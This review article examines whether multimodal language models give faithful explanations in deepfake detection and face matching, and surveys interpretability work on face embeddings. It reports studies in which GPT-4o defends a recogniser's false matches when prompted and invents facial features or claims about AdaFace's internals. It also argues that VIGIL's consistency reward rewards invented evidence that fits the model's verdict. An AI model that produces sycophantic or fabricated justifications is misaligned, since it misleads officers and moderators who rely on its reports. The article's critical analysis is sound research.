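Chen and colleagues tested five open models on TriDF, a dataset of faces and other edited images with annotated flaws. Coverage is the percentage of annotated flaws that an explanation mentions. Unsupported claims are the percentage of mentioned flaws that annotators hadn't marked. The hallucination rate is the percentage of explanations with at least one unsupported claim. Each measure is given before and after adding the method.

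| Model | Accuracy | Coverage | Unsupported claims | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL-3.5-8B | 41.8 → 54.6 | 2.7 → 22.4 | 97.5 → 64.1 | 100.0 → 78.8 |
| InternVL-3.5-14B | 42.1 → 53.2 | 4.0 → 20.5 | 97.6 → 79.6 | 99.8 → 94.5 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 56.5 → 60.9 | 22.8 → 11.1 | 65.4 → 65.4 | 87.4 → 72.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.1 → 64.1 | 25.6 → 18.8 | 80.7 → 75.7 | 99.9 → 93.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69.7 → 69.7 | 7.0 → 10.9 | 93.8 → 87.2 | 98.9 → 95.6 |

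The headline improvements of "up to 12.8%" in accuracy and "up to 21.3%" in hallucination rate are percentage points, and both come from the model in the first row. That model's accuracy rose by 31% in relative terms. Its hallucination rate started at 100%, so the relative drop is also 21.3%. The best of the five detectors barely improved in accuracy.

Part of the improvement in the explanation scores comes from better detection, because the scoring counts a model's explanation as entirely unsupported if the model classifies a fake as authentic. If a model catches 20 of 100 fakes and half of its claims about those 20 are unsupported, its score is (80 × 100% + 20 × 50%) / 100, or 90% unsupported. If it caught 60 fakes and explained them no better, the score would fall to 70%. Scoring only the fakes that a model catches both with and without the method would separate the two effects.

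MiMo-VL's hallucination rate probably fell because the model made fewer claims. Its coverage halved while its share of unsupported claims didn't change, and an explanation with fewer claims has fewer chances to contain an error.

The choice of regions also matters less than the method's design suggests. Chen and colleagues tested InternVL-3.5-8B using the eyes, nose and mouth instead of the regions found by blurring. The share of claims that were unsupported fell to 67.3%, a drop about nine-tenths as large as the full method's. Simply asking the model to give evidence before its verdict raised accuracy to 51.1%, but 85.5% of its claims were still unsupported.

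The regions also don't show what caused the verdict. Chen and colleagues present them only as places to look for evidence. In the last step, the model is asked to weigh the observations against the whole image, so the verdict could depend on something outside all three regions.

### Choosing parts of the face, then examining them

Li and colleagues' VIGIL is a model trained only for faces. It first writes an overall impression of the image, then lists the facial parts it will inspect, describes each of them and gives a verdict. For the descriptions, it gets help from two other networks, one of which analyses frequencies while the other picks up fine detail in the pixels. The system averages their output over each part, such as the mouth, and adds the result to the list of numbers that stands for "mouth" inside the language model:

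new vector for "mouth" = old vector + γ × evidence from the mouth

The model learns the size of γ in training. The system withholds this evidence while the model selects which parts to inspect, so that the selection doesn't just follow the strongest signal. But the system adds a summary of the whole face at the start, and that summary gives more weight to parts with unusual frequencies, so the selection is not fully independent of the other two networks.

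In one example, VIGIL first described a generated portrait of a man as probably a genuine photograph. It then selected the mouth and left eyebrow, reported "periodic anomalies" in the frequencies around the mouth, and changed its classification to fake. A journalist can't check for these anomalies by looking at the portrait. She also can't tell whether the phrase describes what the frequency network computed, because the language model received a list of numbers and may have used a phrase that was common in its training explanations.

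After fine-tuning, Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning with this reward:

reward = accuracy + 0.4 × parts + 0.4 × consistency + 0.2 × format

The "parts" score checks that VIGIL examined the parts it had planned to, that these parts exist in the image, and that there aren't too many. For the "consistency" score, another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, predicts the verdict from the evidence without seeing the final answer. VIGIL earns this score only if the prediction matches its own verdict and that verdict is correct.

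Li and colleagues intend the consistency score to stop the model from picking a verdict and then inventing evidence for it. But DeepSeek scores only the text, so it can't check whether a seam the model describes is in the image. When the image is fake, an invented seam scores as high as a real one. The reward therefore trains the model to write evidence that fits its verdict, even if the evidence is invented.

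VIGIL detects fakes well. Li and colleagues trained it on 40,000 images, with fakes from only three older generators. They tested it on OmniFake, their own face dataset, which includes fakes from newer generators and images from social media. VIGIL classified 93.1% of the images correctly, compared with 88.8% for the best detector that doesn't write explanations, 75.0% for Gemini-3-Pro with prompting alone, and 59.4% for the open model they built VIGIL on, before this training.

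In a version without reinforcement learning, setting the evidence from the two extra networks to zero lowered average accuracy from 90.6% to 85.0%, so the evidence affects verdicts in general. To check a particular sentence about the mouth, someone could set only the mouth's evidence to zero and see whether the verdict changes.

### Better detection, better reasons?

Narang and colleagues score an explanation by how well it agrees with a reference explanation. A small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, extracts two lists from each text, one of suspicious objects or regions (entities) and one of the flaws given as evidence. It then checks which items in each list the other text supports. Suppose a detector's explanation gives four pieces of evidence and the reference supports one, a precision of 0.25. The reference gives five and the explanation covers two, a recall of 0.4. The evidence score is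 their harmonic mean:

2 × 0.25 × 0.4 / (0.25 + 0.4) = 0.31

The table compares results on fakes from generators represented in training with results on fakes from new generators. Detection is measured by the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of flagged images that are fake and the share of fakes that are flagged. BERTScore is an older measure of how similar two texts are in meaning.

| Model | Detection (%) | BERTScore | Evidence score |
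|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B, fine-tuned | 96.2 → 25.1 | 0.703 → 0.642 | 0.361 → 0.200 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, fine-tuned | 94.1 → 33.4 | 0.702 → 0.646 | 0.371 → 0.221 |
| InternVL-3.5-14B, fine-tuned | 83.7 → 42.3 | 0.686 → 0.646 | 0.315 → 0.205 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, prompted | 75.3 → 71.8 | 0.630 → 0.618 | 0.170 → 0.135 |
| GPT-5-mini, prompted | 58.9 → 50.5 | 0.602 → 0.599 | 0.170 → 0.168 |

Fine-tuned LLaVA went from nearly perfect detection to missing most fakes, but its explanations still sounded right and its BERTScore hardly changed. The evidence score fell further, so it is a better warning that detection is failing.

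On the new generators, LLaVA still had a higher evidence score than Gemini, although Gemini was by far the better detector. LLaVA had probably learned from fine-tuning what kinds of flaws the references tend to mention. Qwen3.5-4B compares two texts and never receives the image, so a good guess about what the reference contains raises the evidence score as much as finding a flaw in the image does.

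The same dataset was the basis of a public competition, which Narang, Kuckreja and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Deepfake Detection Challenge*, describe. Teams had to classify 200,000 hidden test images and explain each verdict twice, once for experts and once for everyone else. These are the five finalists:

| Team | Detection | Entity score | Evidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel Sleuth | 0.942 | 0.528 | 0.421 |
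| Antvengers | 0.948 | 0.508 | 0.394 |
| MSUteam | 0.934 | 0.499 | 0.393 |
| Team1 | 0.917 | 0.516 | 0.402 |
| HIT VIRLAB | 0.926 | 0.447 | 0.344 |

Team1 had the weakest detection score but the second-best evidence score. Narang and colleagues conclude that detection and explanation are distinct abilities, which seems right. But the gap between 0.94 and 0.42 makes the explanations look worse than they are. When five people independently explained the same ten fakes, their explanations agreed at only 0.50 for entities and 0.44 for evidence. An image can have several flaws, and two people may mention different ones. The winning team's score was close to this level of agreement, though the comparison is rough because the sample was small and the competition's references were machine-written.

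Pixel Sleuth and Antvengers, the top two teams, used one set of networks to classify the image and a separate language model to write the explanation, so the explanation is at best a well-informed second opinion on the image. HIT VIRLAB instead fed its detector's internal features into the language model, and it came last on both explanation scores. Its explanations weren't necessarily less faithful, because the scores don't measure whether an explanation is linked to the detector. The evidence score makes up only 15% of the final mark, compared with 50% for detection.

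### What people preferred

Narang and colleagues also asked ten people from research groups at the authors' institutions to rate the explanations in the dataset. This group doesn't represent the general public. The raters preferred the short explanations for general users by 46.5% to 38.3%, and the detailed ones for technical users by 73.9% to 7.5%. The short explanations scored 3.94 out of 5 overall and 4.11 for ease of understanding.

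More surprisingly, the raters preferred the models' detailed explanations to ones written by people, by 61.8% to 30.0%. The models' explanations did best on specificity and completeness, but raters also preferred them on grounding, by 60.3% to 32.5%.

The models that wrote the rated explanations had the original photograph and the edit instruction. A deployed detector has neither, so its explanations would probably score lower. The ratings also measure what people like to read, and a list of specific flaws can appeal to readers even if the detector used none of them.

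### Language models as judges

Human ratings are slow to collect, so Kuckreja and colleagues trained a language model to judge explanations using the image. They started with the reference explanations, which were based on human annotations and counted as a 5. One model wrote four worse versions of each, aimed at ratings of 1 to 4. A second model rated these versions, and the first rewrote any that missed their target rating. The team then paraphrased all the explanations so that the judge couldn't learn to recognise good ones by their style.

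The larger of the two judges picked the better of two explanations in 96.2% of test pairs. On a smaller set that two human experts had rated, it agreed with them 98.9% of the time. Qwen3-VL-235B, a much larger model with no special training for the task, did slightly better on this smaller set, at 99.4%. The smaller set included only cases where the two experts agreed, which leaves out the hard ones. The bad explanations were also deliberately spoiled versions of good ones, which may be easier to spot than the mistakes of real detectors.

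Using the judge seems more informative than comparing texts. Kuckreja and colleagues scored explanations from 16 models, and 15 of them had a BERTScore between 0.53 and 0.62. A specialised detector called SIDA and the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-235B were only 0.02 apart on BERTScore, but the smaller judge rated SIDA 2.32 and Qwen3-VL-235B 3.43.

In training and testing, the judge receives the true label along with the image, so it can give a low score to an argument that supports the wrong verdict without finding any flaw in the image. This is fine for comparing detectors on a benchmark, but a moderator with a suspect image has no true label to give the judge.

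Kuckreja and colleagues also had ten people compare explanations for 20 images on criteria that included faithfulness. For 14 of the images, the majority chose the reference explanations based on human annotations. But the participants couldn't know what had led any model to its verdict, so their votes can't be evidence of faithfulness in the sense used here.

Li and colleagues had two general models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3-Pro, grade 1,000 explanations. VIGIL averaged 4.74 from GPT-5.5 and 4.49 from Gemini, compared with 4.17 and 4.04 for Veritas, an earlier detector that also writes explanations. Gemini gave its own explanations 3.08, lower than the 3.46 they got from GPT-5.5, so it didn't obviously favour itself. But when the two models were tested as detectors on OmniFake, GPT-5.5 misclassified more than a quarter of the images and Gemini exactly a quarter. They may be able to tell whether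 an explanation is specific and well organised, but they are poorly placed to confirm a subtle flaw around the mouth that they might have missed themselves.

No judge of this kind can measure faithfulness, however well it detects visual flaws. Two detectors could call the same image fake and give the same explanation, even though one relied on the flaw mentioned in the explanation and the other on a compression trace. The judge would receive identical inputs for both, so it would have to give them the same grade, although only one explanation is faithful.

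### Changing what the explanation mentions

Testing an explanation's faithfulness requires changing what the explanation mentions and running the detector again. For forged speech, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-Grounded Explanation Generation for Speech Deepfake Detection*, slightly adjusted the loudness of the parts of a recording that a language model had named, and measured how much the detector's output changed. The image studies above rely mainly on annotations, reference texts and judges instead.

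XPlainVerse's edited fakes have genuine originals, so the test suggested earlier for heat maps, pasting the original pixels back, would work here too. If an explanation cites a potted plant, a researcher could restore the original plant and see whether the verdict changes. With an open model, she can read the probability of the word "fake", which may shift even when the verdict doesn't.

Even a large drop in that probability wouldn't show that the model had relied on the flaw described in the explanation rather than on something else about the plant. Testing a sentence about a missing shadow would require a narrower edit, such as painting in the shadow without changing the plant.

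The test also works in reverse. A researcher could add a faint seam along the jaw in a real photograph that the model correctly classifies. If the model's answer changes to "fake" and its explanation mentions only smooth skin on the forehead, the explanation has left out the cause. The test needs only the model's answers, so it would also work on commercial models. The researcher would have to repeat it many times, though, because the same model can word its reasons differently from one run to the next.

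## Can a language model explain why two faces match?

There are two ways to use a language model when checking whether two photographs show the same person. It can make the decision and give reasons, as the deepfake detectors in the previous section did, or it can comment on the photographs and the score after a face recognition system has made the decision. An officer might read the same paragraph about eyebrows and jawlines in both cases.

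In the second case, we can't assume that the text reports what the recogniser used. A score such as 0.30 doesn't show whether the eyes, a cap or a bad crop produced it, so the language model has to guess from the photographs. Its comments may be true of the faces, but they are its own assessment, not an account of how the recogniser reached the score.

*Found in Translation* (2025) gives small language models a table of how much each area of the face contributed to the recogniser's score, and the models put the table into words. A reader can check the text against the table, but the text can't be more faithful to the recogniser's decision than the table is.

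### Defending the wrong verdict

*Foundation versus Domain-specific Models* (Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, could explain the decisions of AdaFace, a face recognition network. The study used 200 pairs of photographs from LFW, 50 for each of AdaFace's four possible results, and tried three prompts. The first gave AdaFace's score and verdict and asked why the verdict was right. The second gave only the score and asked GPT-4o to explain it. The third did not mention a recogniser and asked whether the photographs showed the same person. The table shows how many of the 50 pairs in each group GPT-4o got right.

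| AdaFace's result | Given score and verdict | Given score only | Given neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| False match | 6 | 12 | 50 |
| False non-match | 10 | 38 | 50 |
| Correct match | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Correct rejection | 50 | 50 | 50 |

GPT-4o judged every pair correctly when the prompt didn't suggest an answer. When the prompt included the verdict and asked why two strangers were the same person, which more or less invited a defense, it defended 44 of the 50 false matches. A second prompt gave the verdict without inviting a defense, and GPT-4o still agreed with 38 of them. Sony and colleagues found that it often noted mismatches, such as different jaw widths, but still called the pair a match.

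GPT-4o attributed one false match to AdaFace aligning the eye spacing, nose shape and lip proportions while ignoring the hair, the lighting and a cap. It had no access to AdaFace's calculation, so it could not have determined this. Some of AdaFace's errors occurred because face detection had failed and the crop showed a different person. Comparing facial features could not faithfully explain those errors.

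An officer who wants a useful second opinion should therefore ask the language model before it receives the score. It is less clear how good that opinion would be on difficult images. On 4,000 hard pairs from IJB-S, which includes surveillance images, GPT-4o was right 74% of the time and AdaFace 42%. But the researchers had picked the 2,000 different-person pairs because AdaFace gave them high scores, and AdaFace got all of these wrong. On a broader sample, combining GPT-4o's scores with AdaFace's did not improve the results.

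### VerLM

Hannan, Bukhari and colleagues (2026), in *VerLM*, connected a language model directly to a recogniser's embeddings. Their system works as follows:

1. A face recognition network called VGGFace turns each photograph into an embedding.
2. A projection layer turns each embedding into a sequence of vectors in the format the language model uses for words.
3. The system joins the two sequences, with a separator token between them, and adds the user's prompt.
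4. A "cross-projection" layer mixes the whole sequence, so that information about one face can be compared with information about the other.
5. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, writes the answer.

GPT-2 gets all its information about the two faces from their embeddings, not from pixels, so its input is closer than GPT-4o's to what a recogniser compares. However, the last stage of training adjusts the whole system, including the face network, so the text is no longer about the original recogniser. Also, nothing in the design ensures that the features GPT-2 names are ones the embeddings encode.

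VerLM learned from explanations of 79,771 face pairs, of which 7,689 showed the same person. To produce these explanations, Llama 3.2, a multimodal language model from Meta, first described each face separately. It then used the two descriptions and the correct answer to write a paragraph on the similarities and differences. One set of paragraphs averages 53 words, and a more detailed set averages 122.

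Because Llama worked from its own descriptions in the second step, a difference in wording could appear in the explanation as a difference between the faces. In one published example, two photographs of a woman supposedly differ in "the level of detail regarding facial hair". Hannan and colleagues write that human annotators verified the explanations, but don't report how many annotators there were, what they checked or how much they rejected.

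The published results measure only how closely VerLM's text resembles Llama's. On METEOR, which compares wording and allows for synonyms, VerLM scored 0.399 on the short explanations and 0.355 on the long ones. A simpler model without the cross-projection layer scored 0.334 and 0.331. Hannan and colleagues don't report how often VerLM's verdicts are right, although deciding whether the faces match is half of its task. Even a high accuracy could be misleading, since always answering "different" would be right for 90% of these pairs. They also didn't test whether the features mentioned in VerLM's explanations are in the photographs or affected the verdict.

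The 20 outputs printed in the paper are not encouraging. VerLM gave two pairs of faces almost the same explanation, including a small mole in the first image. Llama had described one man as bald and blue-eyed, but VerLM reported dark brown eyes and a slight variation in hair colour and style. In another case, VerLM described both people as having almond-shaped dark brown eyes and a straight nose, then cited eye colour and nose shape as reasons they were different people. Stock phrases like these can still score well on overlap with Llama's paragraphs, which are full of them.

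### Right verdicts, invented features

Sony, Jain and Ross (2026), in *MLLM-based Textual Explanations for Face Comparison*, tested GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash on 10,000 pairs from IJB-S, half of them showing the same person. They report that correct verdicts frequently came with explanations citing features the models had invented or nobody could verify from the images. In one case, GPT-4o correctly matched a profile view with a frontal one. It cited a similar nose, matching ears and consistent eyebrows and eye shape, then added that the profile view affected how visible the nose and lips were.

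Sony and colleagues described the invented features as appearing "frequently" but didn't count them. The finding seems plausible, given how often general models made unsupported claims about forged images, but it is based on reading examples.

They also gave the models the scores of six face recognition networks, with or without those networks' decisions. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that were right. The models could answer "uncertain", which counts as wrong here.

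| System | Same person | Different people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with scores | 69.0 | 76.9 |
| GPT-4o with scores and decisions | 75.1 | 98.6 |
| Gemini with scores and decisions | 95.9 | 91.2 |
| Commercial face recognition system | 99.7 | 100 |

AdaFace, one of the six networks, correctly matched about 93% of the same-person pairs in IJB-S by itself in the 2025 study. That figure is for a false match rate of 0.01%, the same rate the 2026 study used for the networks' decisions. GPT-4o would probably have done better on these pairs by copying AdaFace's decision than by weighing six decisions against the photographs. GPT-4o got some same-person pairs wrong even when the prompt included the correct answer, mostly because of extreme poses.

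More accurate verdicts didn't reliably come with better explanations. This makes sense because a score indicates which conclusion the model should argue for but contains no information about features such as the nose or ears.

### A likelihood ratio for a paragraph

Sony, Jain and Ross also propose a way to measure how strongly an explanation supports a match. It borrows the likelihood ratio that forensic scientists use for similarity scores and applies it to text:

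1. Give GPT-4o 13,200 pairs along with the correct answers, and have it explain each one.
2. Use a text embedding model to turn every explanation into 1,536 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Then compress these to a shorter list that keeps 97% of the variation.
3. Fit one probability distribution to the explanations of same-person pairs and another to the explanations of different-person pairs. Each is a mixture of four bell curves.
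4. Have the model explain a new pair without the answer, and convert this text to numbers in the same way.
5. Divide the density of the first distribution at that point by the density of the second. This is the likelihood ratio, Λ.
6. Convert it to a score between 0 and 1 with the formula Λ / (1 + Λ).

Suppose the list has only one number, and each distribution is a single bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The same-person explanations are centred on 1 and the different-person explanations on −1. A new explanation at 0.5 has a density of 0.352 under the first curve and 0.130 under the second. The ratio is 0.352 / 0.130, or about 2.7, and the score is 2.7 / (1 + 2.7), or 0.73. An explanation at −0.5 would score 0.27.

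The ratio measures how closely a text resembles what GPT-4o writes when told that the faces match. Since the explanations include the verdict, much of the ratio may come from the word "match". A text with five invented similarities could score higher than a cautious one with a single real similarity. Sony and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is a proxy for reliability and doesn't check the text against the images.

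It also isn't a likelihood ratio that a court could use, because the two distributions come from texts the model wrote after being given the answer. Suppose a model that isn't given the answer concludes "match" for 80% of same-person pairs and 20% of different-person pairs. The correct likelihood ratio for that conclusion is 80 / 20, or 4. If the same model writes "match" for 99% of same-person pairs and 1% of different-person pairs when it is given the answer, this method could produce a ratio near 99. Researchers could remove this problem by fitting the distributions to explanations the model writes without being given the answer, using pairs whose identities the researchers know.

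The study's table shows that adding recognisers' scores separated the two groups of explanations less clearly, although its text states the opposite. One measure, the silhouette coefficient, runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when explanations lie closer to their own group than to the other. It was 0.22 without scores, 0.18 with scores and 0.25 with scores and decisions. The other four measures show the same pattern. Separation improved only when the prompt included the recognisers' decisions, which suggests that the explanations repeated those decisions.

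### Language models as face matchers

A language model that makes the decision itself at least has a verdict of its own to explain, but the verdict has to be good enough to be worth explaining. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025), in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition*, asked 27 open models whether two images showed the same person, yes or no. Guessing would score 50%. Several models scored almost exactly that, and the best was Qwen2-VL-7B:

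| Test | Qwen2-VL-7B | Dedicated face recognition network |
|---|---|---|
| LFW, everyday photographs | 93.3% | 99.8% |
| CPLFW, different poses | 75.3% | 92.1% |
| CALFW, different ages | 72.0% | 95.5% |
| AgeDB, ages 30 years apart | 66.0% | 98.3% |

On another dataset, Qwen2-VL-7B was right for 76.7% of pairs of white faces and 60.4% of pairs of Black faces. The dedicated network scored 99.3% and 98.3%.

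A yes-or-no answer also can't be compared with a threshold, so an operator can't make the system stricter. Asking for a score helps only if the model gives enough different scores. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) tested nine models, one of which gave only two different scores. Only four produced scores fine-grained enough to set a false match rate of 0.1%.

Newer models do much better. *Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition*, published by Estrada-Real and colleagues in August 2026, tested four open models on 200,000 pairs made from LFW, half of them showing the same person. Each model gave every pair a score from 0 to 1 and a written justification. The researchers then gave the output of two models to a third, which made the final decision. The table shows error rates in per cent.

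| System | Equal error rate | True matches missed at 0.1% false match rate | Missed at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MagFace, a dedicated network | 5.57 | 6.12 | 6.20 |
| AdaFace, a dedicated network | 5.62 | 6.05 | 6.13 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 1.30 | 6.88 | 21.38 |
| Qwen3-VL (8B) | 1.52 | 15.50 | 42.65 |
| Ovis 2.6 (30B) | 2.99 | 36.85 | 65.22 |
| InternVL3 (8B) | 3.29 | 34.13 | 63.58 |
| Gemma deciding, with Qwen's and InternVL3's output | 1.06 | 7.20 | 30.52 |

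Gemma's equal error rate was about a quarter of that of the dedicated networks. But at a false match rate of 0.01%, which is closer to what border control or a large police search needs, it missed more than a fifth of the true matches. Combining it with other models increased the share of missed matches.

The models mostly gave scores in steps of 0.05, which probably explains part of the drop. At a false match rate of 0.01%, only ten of 100,000 different-person pairs can pass. If 200 of those pairs score 0.95, the threshold has to be higher than 0.95, and it then also rejects every same-person pair with that score.

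### Why the dedicated networks did so badly

An equal error rate above 5% is strange for AdaFace on LFW, where dedicated networks normally get more than 99% of pairs right. In the 2025 study by Sony and colleagues, AdaFace missed 0.91% of true matches on tightly cropped LFW faces at a false match rate of 0.01%. Its equal error rate there must have been below 0.91%, which would beat both Gemma and the combination.

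Cropping has a large effect. When Sony and colleagues gave AdaFace the whole LFW image, it missed 22.7% of true matches. (The fusion paper cites this result as a case of a general model beating AdaFace, but omits AdaFace's result on cropped faces.) Estrada-Real and colleagues cropped the faces for the dedicated networks, so the full background doesn't explain those networks' errors. But all three networks received crops from the same alignment software, and each missed about 6% of true matches. Making the threshold ten times stricter hardly changed that figure.

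This pattern suggests that something went wrong with about 6% of the same-person pairs before the networks compared them. LFW photographs often contain a second face, and the software may sometimes have cropped the wrong one. If it did so in 3% of photographs, both crops would be correct in about 94% of pairs (0.97 × 0.97), leaving the observed 6%. I think this is the most likely explanation, though the study doesn't test it. Bad crops couldn't affect the language models, which received the uncropped images. Inspecting the roughly 6,000 true matches that AdaFace missed, or running AdaFace on the standard LFW crops, could settle the question.

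### Comparing faces or recognising celebrities?

The language models may also have recognised some of the people. LFW consists of photographs from the web, mostly of public figures, and has been online since 2007. A model trained on captioned images could recognise the same president in both photographs and answer "same person" without comparing facial features. If it then gave similar noses as the reason, the explanation would be unfaithful even if its description of the noses was accurate.

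The choice of pairs could make this worse. LFW contains 242,257 possible same-person pairs, and 140,185 of them (530 × 529 / 2) come from its 530 photographs of George W. Bush. If Estrada-Real and colleagues drew their 100,000 same-person pairs at random, more than half would show him.

Estrada-Real and colleagues mention that the models may have been trained on public datasets, but didn't test for it. The same doubt applies to GPT-4o's perfect result on 200 LFW pairs. The best test would use photographs that have never been published. An easier test would compare results for the most famous people in LFW with results for people who have only two or three photographs in it.

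### What the written reasons added

The fusion study also tested whether written justifications help another model decide. The table shows the lowest equal error rate for each kind of input.

| What the deciding model received | Best equal error rate |
|---|---|
| Two scores | 1.17% |
| Two scores and their justifications | 1.22% |
| Two scores and the photographs | 1.08% |
| Two scores, their justifications and the photographs | 1.06% |

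The justifications made almost no difference. Given only scores, the deciding model mostly averaged them. Given justifications but no photographs, it tended to side with the lower score when the two scores disagreed strongly. The text therefore influenced some decisions, but not enough to reduce the errors overall. Either the justifications contained little evidence beyond the score, or the deciding model couldn't use that evidence.

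Estrada-Real and colleagues judged the explanations by hand, inspecting three cases per model: a correct verdict close to the threshold, the most confident false match and the most confident false non-match. They reasonably point out that no reference explanation exists for a pair of faces, so an automatic comparison of texts could give high scores to fluent but meaningless explanations. But a dozen or so hand-picked cases can't show how often the models invent features.

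In one of these cases, Gemma gave a false match a score of 0.92. It described the eyes, nose and mouth as nearly identical, and the researchers judged the explanation specific and grounded in the images. The two people did look alike, but the explanation gave no indication of how many other people share those features.

The explanations were most useful when a comparison had gone badly wrong. InternVL3 gave two photographs of the same person a low score, with the explanation that one face was male and the other female. The first photograph contained a second face, and the model had apparently compared the wrong one. An operator who reads the explanation beside the photographs can spot the mistake in seconds, which the score alone wouldn't allow.

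## What have these models learned inside, and what does interpretability research add?

Heat maps show which part of a face mattered to the decision, but not what the network represents there. To find out, researchers have to examine the numbers inside the network and work out what they stand for.

This field is called mechanistic interpretability. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) divides its methods into observation, which leaves the network as it is, and intervention, which changes something and measures the effect. Observation can show that a network holds information about age, but only an intervention can show that this information affects the output.

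### Age, sex and pose in a face embedding

Dhar, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *How are attributes expressed in face DCNNs?*, studied two networks trained only to tell people apart. They measured how much information each layer held about sex, age and yaw (how far the head is turned to the side). To do this, they trained a separate network to distinguish correct pairings of an embedding and an attribute from shuffled ones. The easier this is, the more information the embedding holds about the attribute.

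In the final layer of both networks, embeddings contained the most information about age, less about sex and the least about yaw. Even so, a simple linear model could estimate yaw from one network's embeddings with an error of 11.65 degrees, compared with 8.64 degrees at an earlier layer. Information about yaw fell quickly during training, which makes sense because the networks have to recognize the same person at different head angles. In *Face Attributes as Cues for Deep Face Recognition Understanding*, Diniz and Schwartz (2021) predicted facial attributes from hidden layers and came within 3 percentage points of networks trained for that purpose.

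The evidence from Dhar and colleagues doesn't establish their inference that age matters more than sex or yaw for recognising people. As they point out, most photographs in their test set were taken over a short period, so age can correlate with identity. An embedding that reveals who someone is may therefore also reveal their age.

An attribute can also be easy to read from embeddings yet hardly affect how the system compares faces. Suppose embeddings have a value of 0.02 along some direction for older people and −0.02 for younger people. If little else varies along that direction, a classifier can read age from it quite reliably. But when the system compares two older people, the direction adds only 0.0004 (0.02 × 0.02) to their cosine similarity.

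### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Dhar and colleagues had to choose their attributes in advance, but researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to look for features without a predefined list. This method assumes that a network represents each feature as a direction in its activation space, and that it can represent more features than the space has dimensions because only a few are present in any one image.

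The autoencoder has two parts. An encoder turns an activation x into a long list of feature values, most of them zero. A decoder multiplies each value by that feature's direction and adds up the results to reconstruct x. Training adjusts both parts to minimise:

loss = squared distance between x and its reconstruction + λ × sum of the feature values

The first term rewards accuracy, and the second rewards using few features. The number λ sets the balance between them.

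In a simple example, each activation has two numbers, and the dictionary has three directions: beard (1, 0), glasses (0, 1) and hat (0.6, 0.8). One man's activation is (3, 4), and λ is 0.1.

| Feature values | Reconstruction | Squared error | Sum of values | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Beard 3, glasses 4 | (3, 4) | 0 | 7 | 0.70 |
| Hat 5 | (3, 4) | 0 | 5 | 0.50 |
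| Hat 4.95 | (2.97, 3.96) | 0.0025 | 4.95 | 0.4975 |

The hat gives the lowest loss, even though the man might have a beard and glasses but no hat. The last row shows a side effect called shrinkage, where slightly understating a feature lowers the loss because it reduces the penalty. Newer versions avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the largest k values.

The directions don't depend on the choice of axes, unlike the individual entries of an embedding. If someone rotated all the embeddings, the best dictionary would rotate with them. But *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that reconstruction can't reliably separate two features that always occur together. If every man with a moustache in the training photographs also had a beard, one direction would be enough to represent both.

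### SCOUT: finding "bald" and turning it up

*Investigating the Interpretability of Biometric Face Templates Using Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) applied the method to face embeddings, and Rot, Jutreša and colleagues (2025), in *FaceMINT*, built a software library for it. With FaceMINT, a person still mostly has to look at the images that activate a feature and decide what it stands for. Todorov, Rot and colleagues (2026), in *SCOUT*, published in August, automated this step. Their system works as follows:

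1. **Decompose the embeddings.** They trained a separate sparse autoencoder for each of four face recognition networks, using about 17 million embeddings. Each has 8,192 features, of which about 32 are active for a given face.
2. **Link features to a concept.** CLIP, a model that scores how well an image fits a text, compares photographs with phrases such as "bald person" and "thick hair". The system takes the 1,024 images that fit "bald" best and the 1,024 that fit it worst. A feature active in 70% of the first group and 5% of the second has a selectivity of 0.65. The system takes the ten most selective features and keeps those for which CLIP classifies at least 80% of the 10,000 most activating images as bald.
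3. **Reconstruct a face.** A decoder, which is a separate network, draws a face from an embedding.
4. **Change the feature.** The system adds the feature's direction d to an embedding x with strength α, then scales the result back to length 1:

new x = (x + α × d) / length of (x + α × d)

CLIP measures the effect by scoring the faces drawn before and after the change, using phrases other than those used to select the feature. At a strength of 0.4, the average score for baldness rose by between 0.283 and 0.527, depending on the network. For four other concepts in one of the networks, two decoders drew changes in the same direction, so the effect probably doesn't come from a quirk of one decoder.

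Todorov and colleagues also compared SCOUT with two methods that edit a picture and run it through the recogniser again. The table shows each method's largest gain, followed by the cosine between the edited and original embeddings.

| Attribute | SCOUT | StyleCLIP | W+ Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bald | 0.92, 0.91 | 0.96, 0.49 | 0.88, 0.55 |
| Smiling | 0.84, 0.86 | 0.92, 0.63 | 0.96, 0.47 |
| Eyeglasses | 0.93, 0.90 | 0.93, 0.71 | 0.96, 0.66 |
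| East Asian | 0.53, 0.76 | 0.71, 0.12 | 0.69, 0.46 |

SCOUT's edits keep the embedding much closer to the original, which Todorov and colleagues treat as preserving identity, but this closeness mostly follows from geometry. Adding a perpendicular direction to an embedding at a strength of 0.4 leaves a cosine similarity with the original of 1 / √(1 + 0.4²), or 0.93. In 512 dimensions, almost every random direction is nearly perpendicular to the embedding, so a random edit would score about as well. The gains are better evidence because they depend on which direction the system picks.

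The comparison is also uneven because the image editors' results pass through the recogniser a second time, while SCOUT's reconstructed faces do not. Nobody has therefore checked that the recogniser would give a man SCOUT's "bald" embedding if he shaved his head. Photographs of the same people with and without glasses would allow a similar check, since their embeddings should differ along the "eyeglasses" direction.

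### Does the feature matter to a match?

Todorov and colleagues tested how the directions affect matching by adding each of the 8,192 to one embedding in a pair, at the high strength of 1. They set the threshold beforehand so that 1% of different-person pairs in LFW would pass as matches. Before the edits, the four networks missed 0.20% to 0.33% of true matches. The most harmful direction raised this to between 0.63% and 0.73%.

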